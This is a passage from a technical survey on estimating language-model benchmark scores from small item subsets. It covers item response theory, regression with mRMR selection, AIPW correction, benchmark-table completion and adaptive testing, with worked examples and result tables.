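The errors fall when the curve uses all six subsets because scores on the six benchmarks are highly correlated, so a model's answers on one help predict its score on another. A tester who only wants an MMLU score has to run all 858 items to get the smaller error.

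The best of 10,000 random subsets is a demanding comparison, because a tester could not know in advance which subset would be best. Even so, random items with a fitted curve did reasonably well, with a median error below 3 points on every benchmark using up to 200 items.

The mean absolute error of *metabench* on MMLU is 0.97 points, about half that of *tinyBenchmarks*. However, the two figures come from different data, and *metabench* had more than ten times as many source models. Kipnis and colleagues ran a better comparison within their own procedure, replacing selection by ability bins with selection from clusters of item parameters. The error rose on all six benchmarks, including from 1.20 to 2.49 points on WinoGrande, and the error on the overall average rose from 0.58 to 0.78. They drew items from each cluster in turn without weighting them, so this tests the clusters and not the whole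 *tinyBenchmarks* method.

They built a second version, which shares no items with the first, for developers who test the same model repeatedly. It has 751 items and an error of 0.68 points on the overall average. The two versions do almost equally well, which suggests that many different subsets would work.

### One ability or several

*metabench* assumes that one ability explains a model's results on each benchmark. Kipnis and colleagues tested this by refitting the 350-item versions with two abilities. The error rose from 1.04 to 1.05 points on MMLU and fell from 1.06 to 0.99 on WinoGrande, which improved the most. A single common factor accounted for 79 percent of the variation in estimated abilities across the six benchmarks.

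These are all tests of knowledge and reasoning, mostly multiple-choice. Other kinds of benchmark are less uniform. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results, fits a separate Rasch model to each of five groups of tasks, including programming, office workflows and operating a graphical interface. Across 55 models, the main common dimension explained 55 percent of the variation in ability, and it took three dimensions to explain 80 percent. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, also needed three factors to explain most of the variation between 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They call the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

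Before merging two benchmarks, a tester can check whether they measure the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) fits two Rasch models to the same results, one with a single ability per language model and one with a separate ability for each benchmark. If the second fits clearly better, a single ability would hide a real difference between a language model's abilities on the two benchmarks. A language model that is strong on one benchmark and weak on the other would get an ability estimate in between, so its predicted scores would be too low on the benchmark where it is strong and too high on the other.

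### Independence between answers and between models

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate answers, which is valid only if the answers are independent once ability is known. Answers to two questions about the same passage may not be independent, because a model that misreads the passage will probably get both wrong. IRT then counts the same evidence twice. If 100 items were 50 pairs of exact duplicates, the true standard error of the ability estimate would be about 1.4 times the calculated one.

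Calibration also treats the source models as independent test-takers, but leaderboard models are often closely related. Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to giving a test to batches of clones. Their 6,875 models came from 1,355 users, about five each, and keeping only the latest model from each user hardly changed the distribution of scores. This is reassuring about the range of abilities in the data. However, two users can fine-tune the same base model, and similar score distributions do not show that the patterns of right and wrong answers are independent.

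### Item properties that hold for new models

Like the other methods that rely on past results, IRT assumes that items have the same properties for new models as they had for the source models. According to *tinyBenchmarks*, errors are likely to be larger for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly.

Psychometricians have a test for this, called differential item functioning. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench with 81 models and 398 items, applies it to closed and open models. It sorts the models into three ability bands and compares the pass rates of closed and open models on each item within each band. To decide how large a difference must be to count, it simulates 5,000 response matrices in which the items work the same way for both groups.

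A simpler check tests the Rasch model's implication that a stronger language model has a better chance of answering each item correctly. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks the language models by overall success and the items by how often models solve them, then measures how often the actual results go against that order. Both checks need results from the kind of language model being assessed, so neither works for a kind that does not exist yet.

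### How many models calibration needs

The precision of a difficulty estimate depends on how many source models have answered the item. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of b for M source models would be 2/√M in the best case, where all abilities are known exactly and every model has an even chance of answering correctly. That is 0.03 for 5,000 models, 0.12 for 300 and 0.58 for 12, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Real calibration is less precise because it must also estimate the abilities and the other parameters.

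Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem by simulation, where the true values are known. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated response matrices with three IRT models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods under 18,000 conditions. Marginal maximum likelihood and similar classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The methods that scale better could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or when their abilities were not normally distributed. These failures occurred even though IRT models generated all the responses, so the data fit the basic theory.

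Both conditions are common in practice. Kipnis and colleagues found that scores on all six of their benchmarks had several peaks and were far from a bell curve. However, they had thousands of models and cut each benchmark to 350 items before calibrating. *tinyBenchmarks* used about 300 source models and variational inference, one of the faster approximations that Jiang and colleagues tested.

Zhou and colleagues calibrated on far fewer models, using 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Their method, PSN-IRT, trains two small neural networks together. One maps a model's identity to an ability, and the other maps an item's identity to the four parameters a, b, c and d. The four-parameter formula then combines these into the probability of a correct answer. PSN-IRT correctly predicted whether held-out answers were right or wrong 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 72 percent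 for four conventional ways of fitting the same formula.

That is good evidence that the method predicts the answers of those 12 models, but weaker evidence about the item parameters. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so many items must share a pattern, and the data give no way to tell those items apart. Zhou and colleagues refitted the method on random subsets of the items and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the original parameters. But the same 12 models supplied the answers each time, so the check does not show whether other models' answers would give similar parameters.

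This affects one of the study's main findings, that the benchmarks are too easy. The best models had abilities well above 3, while the hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1. The strongest models still failed some questions, and in the four-parameter formula such a failure can result from either low feasibility or high difficulty. With 12 models, it is hard to tell which is right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that low feasibility on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reflects vague or flawed questions, but some of those questions may have been too hard for models of that generation.

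Unlike *tinyBenchmarks* and *metabench*, their short test aimed to rank models as people do when they compare answers side by side. Among the stronger models, the 1,000 items with the highest Fisher information gave a Kendall's τ of 0.90 with the human ranking, compared with 0.24 for all 41,871 items. Those values correspond to 20 and 13 correctly ordered pairs out of 21, so the comparison involved only seven models.

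PSN-IRT also estimates each parameter without a margin of error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds margins of error for abilities and difficulties without retraining the networks, so a tester can see when two models are too close to rank.

### Accurate scores from an inaccurate model

Defenders of IRT can accept much of this and reply that a short test only has to produce accurate scores, even if its item parameters aren't true. The p-IRT estimate adds up thousands of probabilities, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the formula gives a 60 percent chance on each of two items and the real chances are 40 and 80 percent, both predictions are wrong, but they still add up to the correct total of 1.2 expected correct answers.

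*metabench* provides evidence for this view. The two-parameter model has no guessing rate, so it must be wrong for multiple-choice questions, which even a very weak language model sometimes answers correctly. Yet on the 350-item version of MMLU, its error was 1.04 points, the same as the three-parameter model's and slightly lower than the four-parameter model's. The final curve, which is fitted to the source models' ability estimates and full scores, corrects some of the distortion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that items chosen by IRT recovered full scores on safety benchmarks with lower error than random subsets of the same size.

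The reply is convincing for target models that resemble the source models, since the scores are tested directly on held-out models. It does not support uses that depend on the parameters themselves, such as discarding a question because its estimated feasibility is low. Prediction errors also need not cancel for an unusual target. If the predictions for a new model are all 3 points too high, the p-IRT estimate will be about 3 points too high. The tester's 100 answers are unlikely to reveal this error, because 3 points is well within the sampling error.

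## Estimating the full score from the subset: regression and bias correction

Several of the methods described so far use a fitted function as their last step. *metabench* converts an ability estimate into a full score with a smooth curve, and SparseEval uses a small neural network. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the whole task is ordinary regression. The inputs are a model's results on the n items of the subset, the output is its full score, and each source model is one training example.

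### Ridge regression

The simplest formula of this kind gives each item a weight:

estimate = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_n s_n

Here s₁ is the model's result on the first item and w₀ is a constant. The weighted anchor score has the same form, with w₀ = 0 and the cluster sizes as weights. Regression instead uses the weights that best reproduce the source models' known full scores.

The classical way is to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. This fails when the subset has more items than there are source models, which is common. With 30 source models and 100 items, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce all 30 full scores exactly, and many of them give absurd estimates for a new model. Ridge regression solves the problem by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

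sum of (full score − estimate)² over the source models + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X holds one source model's results on the subset, and y holds the models' full scores, both after subtracting the averages. I is the identity matrix, and adding λI guarantees exactly one solution. The penalty does not apply to the constant w₀.

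Suppose four source models have full scores of 40, 50, 70 and 80, and the subset has two items that the two weaker models fail and the two stronger ones solve. Without a penalty, w₀ is 45 and any two weights that add up to 30 fit equally well. The estimate for a new model that solves only the first item would be 60 with weights of 15 and 15, but 1,045 with weights of 1,000 and −970. With λ = 1, the only solution is a weight of 10 for each item and w₀ = 50. A model's estimate is then 50 if it solves neither item, 60 if it solves one, and 70 if it solves both.

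The penalty also pulls estimates toward the middle. The two weaker source models average 45 and the two stronger ones 75, but the estimates are 50 and 70. More source models reduce this effect. With 40 in the same pattern, the estimates would be 45.7 and 74.3. Bowyer and colleagues choose λ by leaving out one source model at a time, fitting the formula to the others, and keeping the value that best predicts the left-out models.

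### Adding pairs of items

In ridge regression, a correct answer to an item adds the same amount to the estimate whatever else the model solved. But a weak model can guess the answer to one hard multiple-choice question and is much less likely to guess two. Solving both may therefore be stronger evidence of ability than the two separate weights can capture.

Kernel ridge regression with a quadratic kernel adds a term for each pair of items. With right-or-wrong scoring, the term is 1 if the model solves both items and 0 otherwise. A subset of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, but the method never has to list them. It compares two models by the number c of subset items that both of them solve:

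k = (c + 1)² = 1 + 3c + 2 × c(c − 1)/2

Written out like this, the comparison consists of a constant, 3 for each item that both models solve, and 2 for each pair of items that both solve. If K is the table of these values for every two source models, the method finds one coefficient for each source model:

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

The estimate for the target is α₁k₁ + α₂k₂ + … + α_M k_M, where k₁ compares the target with the first source model. The method fits only M numbers, however many pairs there are.

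Bowyer and colleagues also tried groups of three and four items, but these gave worse estimates, probably because the formula began to fit noise in the data. For graded scores, such as the quality of a document summary, plain ridge regression did better than the quadratic version, perhaps because a graded score already contains the detail that right-or-wrong results provide only in combination.

### Choosing informative items with mRMR

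A regression can use any subset, including a random one, but some subsets predict the full score better than others. Bowyer and colleagues choose items with minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), an established algorithm that favors items that are informative about the full score but not about each other.

The algorithm measures both with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two right-or-wrong items, it is the sum of

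p(a, b) × log(p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b)))

over the four combinations of results a and b. Here p(a, b) is the share of source models with that combination, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares with each result separately. If the items are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b), every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum.

The selection has four steps:

1. For each item, estimate the mutual information between the source models' results on it and their full scores. This is the item's relevance.
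2. Choose the item with the highest relevance.
3. Divide the relevance of each remaining item by its average mutual information with the items already chosen, and add the item with the highest quotient.
4. Repeat step 3 until the subset has n items.

Suppose the algorithm has chosen item 1. Item 2 has a relevance of 0.58 and a redundancy with item 1 of 0.50, while item 3 has a relevance of 0.40 and a redundancy of 0.20. Dividing relevance by redundancy gives 1.16 for item 2 and 2.0 for item 3, so the algorithm chooses item 3 next, although item 2 is more relevant. Ignoring redundancy made the final estimates worse, as did subtracting it from relevance instead of dividing by it.

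mRMR tends to choose items of medium difficulty, while Anchor Points and gp-IRT choose items that represent the whole benchmark. There is a mathematical reason for this. An item's mutual information with anything else cannot exceed the uncertainty in its own results. That uncertainty is 1 bit if half the source models solve the item, but only 0.29 bits if 95 percent do.

The algorithm also ran orders of magnitude faster on right-or-wrong data than the competing selection methods, apart from random sampling. It was more likely to choose the same items when the team changed the random seed or the source models.

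### Results on similar models

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on the Open LLM Leaderboard data and on six benchmarks from HELM-Lite, a smaller version of HELM with results for about 80 models. They used 15, 30 or 50 source models and subsets of 5, 10 or 15 percent of each benchmark, and repeated every test with five random splits. They drew the source models from ten bands of full scores, so the target models' scores rarely fell outside the range used to fit the formula.

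The table shows results for the seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, with 30 source models and 10 percent subsets. Errors are in percentage points, and the averages give less weight to benchmarks where models' scores vary widely.

| Items | Estimate | Average estimation error | Root-mean-square error | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR | Kernel ridge | 1.54 | 1.93 | 0.835 |
| mRMR | Ridge | 1.79 | 2.22 | 0.823 |
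| gp-IRT | gp-IRT | 1.85 | 2.35 | 0.796 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Kernel ridge | 1.86 | 2.31 | 0.800 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Ridge | 1.93 | 2.48 | 0.776 |
| Random | Plain average | 2.80 | 3.54 | 0.770 |
| Anchor Points | Cluster weights | 3.77 | 4.88 | 0.744 |

The best combination has 17 percent less error than gp-IRT, 45 percent less than a random sample and 59 percent less than Anchor Points. It puts 92 percent of model pairs in the right order, compared with 88 percent for the random sample. However, these subsets can be large. Ten percent of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, is about 1,200 items.

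Item selection and regression both contribute to the gain. Replacing ridge with kernel ridge cuts the error by 0.25 points when mRMR selects the items. Replacing the best of 10,000 random subsets with mRMR items cuts it by 0.32 points when kernel ridge estimates the score.

Like Anchor Points, gp-IRT became more accurate when Bowyer and colleagues kept its items but replaced its own estimate with kernel ridge regression.

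Anchor Points items with a fitted regression beat mRMR on one task, predicting the share of programming problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, for k up to 64, with items chosen from single-attempt results. mRMR is at a disadvantage here because problems of medium difficulty for one attempt can be easy for a model that gets 64. Anchor Points did clearly best with subsets of 10 and 15 percent.

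Regression may be unnecessary if the only aim is to rank models. On the same mRMR items, the plain average gave a Kendall's τ of 0.825 and kernel ridge gave 0.822.

The method also worked well on unfamiliar model families. In another test, the team removed a whole family, such as Qwen or Llama, from the source models and estimated its members' scores on six benchmarks. The average error of mRMR with kernel ridge was 1.50 points, compared with 1.52 in the ordinary test. The error of gp-IRT rose from 1.83 to 2.08.

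The advantage disappears when there are very few source models. With only 15, mRMR could not reliably identify the informative items, and gp-IRT's broader selection gave smaller errors, although gp-IRT still ranked models less well. With subsets fixed at 50, 100 or 250 items, the gain from regression also shrank as the ratio of source models to subset items fell.

### The pull towards the middle

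Regression tends to overestimate the scores of the weakest models and underestimate those of the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues saw this as a slight S-shape in their plot of predicted against true scores.

The ridge penalty is only part of the cause. Whenever the inputs leave some uncertainty about the full score, the estimate with the smallest squared error lies between the score indicated by the inputs and the average score of the source models. If a least-squares formula explains 95 percent of the variance in full scores, its estimates will on average be 1.5 points too low for models 30 points above that average and 1.5 points too high for models 30 points below it.

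The choice of items can make this worse. A very strong model may solve every medium-difficulty item in the subset, so an even stronger model would get the same estimate. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise against using their subsets for models much better or much worse than the source models.

### Predict every item, then correct the error

A formula learned from past models can mispredict a new model's score, and running more items does not necessarily correct the error. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), a method they adapted from the statistics of missing data. AIPW predicts the new model's result on every item, then uses the real results on a random subset to correct the predictions.

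The regression works the other way round from the one above. Each case is now an item in the subset instead of a source model. The inputs are the source models' results on that item, and the output is the target's result on it. The tester fits a separate ridge regression for each target, which in effect learns which source models succeed and fail on the same items as the target. The estimate of the full score is

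estimate = observed mean on the subset + (1 − n/N) × (predicted mean on the other items − predicted mean on the subset)

Suppose a benchmark has N = 1,000 items and the target model answers 60 percent of a random sample of n = 50 correctly. The predictions average 0.66 on those 50 items and 0.70 on the other 950, which suggests that the sample was 4 points harder than the rest. The estimated full score is 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.638.

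A second calculation gives the same number and makes the correction easier to see. The predictions average 0.698 over all 1,000 items, and on the subset they are 0.06 too high on average. Subtracting that error from the overall average gives 0.638. Without the correction, combining the 50 real results with the 950 predictions would give 0.695.

Now suppose all the predictions are another 10 points too high. The error on the subset also grows by 10 points, so the estimate is still 0.638. If the predictor gives every item the same value, the formula returns the observed mean of 0.60, as plain random sampling would.

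The predictor's average error on a random subset differs from its average error on the whole benchmark only by chance, and the difference shrinks as the subset grows. The estimate is therefore consistent, meaning that it approaches the true full score as the subset grows, even if the predictor is poor.

A poor predictor instead makes the estimate less precise, because its errors vary more from item to item. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results, Zhang and colleagues show that the variance can fall by a fraction of up to about ρ² when the subset is a small part of the benchmark. With a ρ of 0.7, that would cut the variance by about half and the standard error by 29 percent.

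In small samples, the predictor can look more accurate than it is because it is fitted and tested on the same 50 items. If the regression includes a free constant, its average error on those items is exactly zero, so a gap like the 0.06 in the example cannot appear. The resulting bias shrinks as the subset grows, which is why AIPW is consistent but not exactly unbiased at every sample size.

The correction works only if the subset is random. Suppose the predictions for a new model are accurate on medium-difficulty items but too low on hard ones. The tester would not see this error on a subset of medium items, however large. A random subset includes hard items in proportion to their number. The tester can give some items a higher chance of selection than others, but must then know those chances and weight each result by the inverse of its item's chance, which is the "inverse propensity weighting"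 in the name.

The protection reduces accuracy somewhat on models that resemble the source models. In the test with 30 source models and 10 percent subsets, AIPW had an average error of 2.38 points, compared with 2.80 for a random sample and 1.54 for mRMR with kernel ridge. AIPW is more useful for models that differ from the source models.

### Filling in a table of whole benchmarks

Regression can also predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, without running any items from the first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells in their table (23 percent) contain a score, and their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing ones.

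It first converts percentages to log-odds and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then models the score of model m on benchmark b as

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model offset reflects how strong the model is in general, and the benchmark offset reflects how high scores on that benchmark tend to be. The numbers u₁ and u₂ belong to the model, and v₁ and v₂ belong to the benchmark. Their products capture cases where a model is unusually good at one kind of task. To fit these numbers, BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and finds the models' numbers by ridge regression, then does the reverse, and repeats. Finally, it converts the predictions back to the original scale.

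Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two pairs of numbers because using more made predictions of hidden scores worse. In small parts of the table with no missing scores, such as one covering 11 models and seven benchmarks, two factors explained over 90 percent of the variation between models. In the completed table, the first factor reflects general capability, while the second separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics.

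BenchPress was tested by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress when given the scores of similar models without any names, with a median error of 4.7 points. With the names, its error fell to 3.5, perhaps because it had memorized some of the published results.

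BenchPress also ordered 84 percent of model pairs correctly when their scores on a benchmark differed, and 92 percent when the scores differed by at least five points.

A developer could use BenchPress to run a few benchmarks and predict the others. The best five to run were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.9 points. A cheaper set of five gave 4.5. Both figures understate the error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks using the same table they tested on, and counted the five benchmarks' known scores as predictions with no error.

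The test on 27 newly released models, for which BenchPress was trained only on older models, also counts known scores as perfect predictions. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table, so with ten known, its median error of 0.5 points is the smallest of the errors on the other 11. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 scores, the median error with ten known was still 5.7 points.

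Prediction accuracy varies widely between models. The typical error was 7.6 percent of the true score for the median model and below 15 percent for 74 of the 84 models, but it was about 40 times larger for the worst-predicted model than for the best. Scores were easier to predict for reasoning models, high-scoring models, and models with many known scores or a close counterpart in the table. BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model without a close counterpart.

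It can partly identify its own weak predictions from signs such as disagreement between prediction methods. Among the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. Over all predictions, however, the 90 percent intervals were about 27 points wide. For a model with a true score of 70 percent, running about 31 random items from the benchmark would give an interval of the same width.

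BenchPress also lacks the protection that random selection gives AIPW, because the known scores are not a random sample of the table. Companies choose which benchmarks to report and how to run them, so a prediction is roughly the score a company would publish, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

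## Adapting the test to the model: choosing the next item and deciding when to stop

The methods above choose the subset before the target model answers anything, so weak and strong models usually get the same items. An adaptive test uses the model's answers so far to decide which item comes next, when to stop, or both.

Early work on language models adapted only the number of items. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied the HELM results of 37 models and found that a tenth of the examples gave nearly the same ranking as all of them. With 400 times fewer examples, the models still fell into the same small groups. But models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places, even with all the examples. Perlitz and colleagues therefore built Flash-HELM, which gives a new model a rough rank from a few examples. It then uses more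 computation for higher-ranked models, because their exact order matters most to users. On seven models new to HELM, it cut computation by a factor of up to 200 and changed the ranks only slightly.

Flash-HELM draws its examples at random. To also choose the examples, a tester needs a measure of how informative each one is about the model being tested.

### Fisher information

In the two-parameter model, P = logistic(a(θ − b)) is the chance that a model of ability θ solves an item with discrimination a and difficulty b. Write u = 1 for a right answer and u = 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the answer's likelihood is

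u log P + (1 − u) log(1 − P)

The slope of P as ability changes is aP(1 − P), so the slope of the log-likelihood is

u × a(1 − P) − (1 − u) × aP = a(u − P)

The steeper this slope, the more strongly the answer pushes the ability estimate up or down. The pushes average out to zero, because the average of u is P. Fisher information is the average of their squares:

I(θ) = a² × average of (u − P)² = a²P(1 − P)

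The last step uses the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, P(1 − P), which equals 1/4 − (P − 1/2)². The variance is largest when P = 1/2, meaning the model is equally likely to answer correctly or incorrectly, and this happens exactly where θ = b. An item is therefore most informative about models whose ability equals its difficulty, and its peak information is a²/4.

| Distance between ability and difficulty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
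|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information when a = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Information when a = 2 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its peak information but narrows the peak. For a model whose ability is two units from the item's difficulty, the more discriminating item gives less information. An item that a model solves 99 times in 100 gives only 4 percent of its peak information, which matters for tests of rare failures.

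If the answers are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

SE = 1/√(I₁ + I₂ + … + I_n)

If every item has a = 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.2. If the items are all two units too easy or too hard, it takes 238 answers to reach the same standard error.

Guessing makes an item less informative, because a right answer may be luck. With a guessing rate of 25 percent, the item's peak information is 38 percent lower than it would be without guessing, and the peak lies 0.31/a above the item's difficulty.

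### The adaptive loop on three items

Computerized adaptive testing, which education researchers developed for human exams, repeats a short loop:

1. Start with an ability estimate, usually 0, the average of the source models.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current estimate, and run the item with the most.
3. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies or the budget runs out.

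After a single right answer, the ability with the highest likelihood is infinite. A standard normal prior prevents this by making abilities far from 0 less plausible. The best estimate is then the ability θ at which the sum of a(u − P) over all answers equals θ.

The table gives the information of three invented items at the start and after each possible first answer.

| | a | b | At the start (θ = 0) | After a right answer to C (θ = 1) | After a wrong answer to C (θ = −0.17) |
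|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Item B | 1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Item C | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | used | used |

Items A and C are equally far from the starting ability, but C comes first because of its higher discrimination. If the model solves C, its new ability estimate is the solution of 2(1 − P) = θ, which is θ = 1, where P = 1/2. Item B is then the more informative of the remaining two, so it comes next. If the model fails C, the equation is −2P = θ, which gives about −0.17, and item A comes next. The right answer moves the estimate much further than the wrong one because a model of ability 0 has only a 12 percent chance of solving C.

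On the first path, the estimate rises to 1.28 if the model solves B and falls to 0.83 if it fails. On the second path, the estimate becomes 0.02 if the model solves A and −0.66 if it fails. Two models that each answer one of two items correctly can therefore end up with ability estimates of 0.83 and 0.02.

### Fluid Benchmarking

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used this loop to track models through pretraining, the first phase of training. A fixed subset of items works poorly for this because an early checkpoint is hardly better than chance and a late one may solve most of the items. On HellaSwag, the most informative items changed from very easy to very difficult as the models' ability rose.

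The team calibrated a separate two-parameter model for each of six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the results of 102 source models. They left out relatives of the test models and models that were trained further after pretraining. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six pretraining runs, which gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

They used three measures of quality:

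- Rank distance, their measure of validity, is the gap between a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another benchmark for the same skill, such as ARC and MMLU.
- Total variation is the sum of all the moves up and down between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change from first to last. A curve that only rises has a value of about 1.
- The correlation between scores and the order of the checkpoints is a measure of saturation. It falls when scores stop improving with more training.

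| | Items per benchmark | Rank distance (lower is better) | Total variation (lower is better) | Correlation with training order (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 10 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 0.48 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| Anchor Points | 50 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 50 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 0.86 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 30.5 | 0.69 |
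| Fluid Benchmarking | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| metabench | 143 on average | 8.7 | 17.9 | 0.79 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 143 on average | 8.6 | 5.5 | 0.85 |

Fluid Benchmarking is ahead in every comparison, but by very different margins. Its rank distance is half that of Anchor Points with ten items, yet almost the same as metabench's (8.6 against 8.7). A good fixed subset scored with IRT therefore predicts ranks on another benchmark about as well as the adaptive test does. The adaptive test's clearest advantage is a smoother training curve, with less than a third of metabench's total variation.

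To find out where the gains come from, Hofmann and colleagues also tested random items scored by IRT ability. With 100 items, the rank distance was 16.9 for plain accuracy on random items, 10.6 for IRT ability on random items and 8.7 for the full method, which also chooses items adaptively. IRT scoring accounts for about three quarters of that improvement. For total variation, the three figures were 19.8, 17.8 and 6.1, so about 85 percent of the improvement comes from adaptive choice. With 500 items, adaptive choice improved the rank distance by only 0.1 but cut total variation from 10.9 to 4.9.

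A smoother curve makes it easier to see whether training is still improving the model. During the last 30 percent of OLMo2-7B's training, accuracy on 500 randomly chosen HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while the ability estimate from adaptive testing kept rising.

The method also avoids most questions with wrong answer keys. Strong models tend to be marked wrong on these questions, which lowers their discrimination a and therefore their information, since the formula squares a. In MMLU, a random test of 100 items contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive test.

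These results concern ability estimates, so they can't be compared with the errors of methods that predict the full score. They also come from open models within the range of the calibration data. Items that no source model solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger target model would soon reach those items, and their difficulty estimates would not show which were harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models.

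### ATLAS and a target standard error

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, ATLAS, on finished models. They calibrated a three-parameter item response model, which includes a guessing rate, using results from more than 3,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. ATLAS starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to 0, then draws each later item at random from the five most informative.

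Fluid Benchmarking's main experiments fixed the number of items in advance. ATLAS instead stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a target of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but always uses between 30 and 500 items. The next table gives two errors for each method. The first is the average absolute difference between the method's ability estimate and the estimate from all the calibrated items. The second is the average error in accuracy, in percentage points, after Li and colleagues converted the results with p-IRT, which fills in unasked items with predicted probabilities.

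| | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random items | 0.167; 4.9 points | 0.103; 2.1 points | 0.240; 2.4 points |
| tinyBenchmarks, 97 to 100 items | 0.204; 5.0 points | 0.145; 2.5 points | 0.198; 1.9 points |
| metabench | 0.152; 5.4 points (133 items) | 0.084; 1.7 points (154 items) | 0.514; 5.0 points (93 items) |
| ATLAS, target 0.1 | 0.155; 4.8 points (70 items) | 0.064; 2.3 points (48 items) | 0.157; 2.0 points (41 items) |
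| ATLAS, target 0.3 | 0.179; 5.0 points (32 items) | 0.071; 2.3 points (30 items) | 0.165; 2.1 points (30 items) |

ATLAS gives the best ability estimates on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag and comes close to metabench on WinoGrande. It has no clear lead in estimating accuracy, and 100 random items did slightly better on TruthfulQA. Its main advantage is a shorter test, since about 30 adaptively chosen items gave roughly the same accuracy error as 100 random ones.

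Converting ability to accuracy may cause much of the remaining error. In this comparison, estimates from the metabench items for WinoGrande were off by 5.4 points on average. Kipnis and colleagues, using their own fitted curve, had reported a root-mean-square error of 1.66 points from a WinoGrande subset of the same size. The two studies used different collections of models, but that seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

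The standard errors also look too small. If a standard error of 0.1 were accurate, the average absolute error would be about 0.08. The observed average was below that on TruthfulQA, but almost twice as large on WinoGrande and HellaSwag. One likely reason is that the formula treats the item parameters as exact. The loop makes this worse because it favours items with high estimated discrimination, including items whose discrimination the calibration overestimated by chance. A low standard error is still a reasonable signal to stop, but the tester should check it on held-out models before reporting it as a margin of error.

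The calibration carried over to other models with somewhat larger errors. When Li and colleagues withheld all 321 models of the Mixtral family from the calibration, the accuracy error on ARC rose from about 3.3 to 4.4 points. It rose by the same amount when they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested on later ones.

### Choosing items without item response theory

*BayesAME*, by Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), predicts the missing answers without first estimating ability and difficulty. Its initial prediction for each item is the source models' average result. Pairs of items on which the source models had similar results get a high covariance, so the target's answer to one also changes the prediction for the other. The estimate of the full score combines real and predicted answers, and the same calculation gives its variance. The method then picks the item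 whose answer should reduce that variance the most.

This choice works only if the items differ in their past results. When many items have identical results, which is common with few source models and right-or-wrong scores, BayesAME selects items at random and corrects its predictions using their errors on the sample, much as AIPW does.

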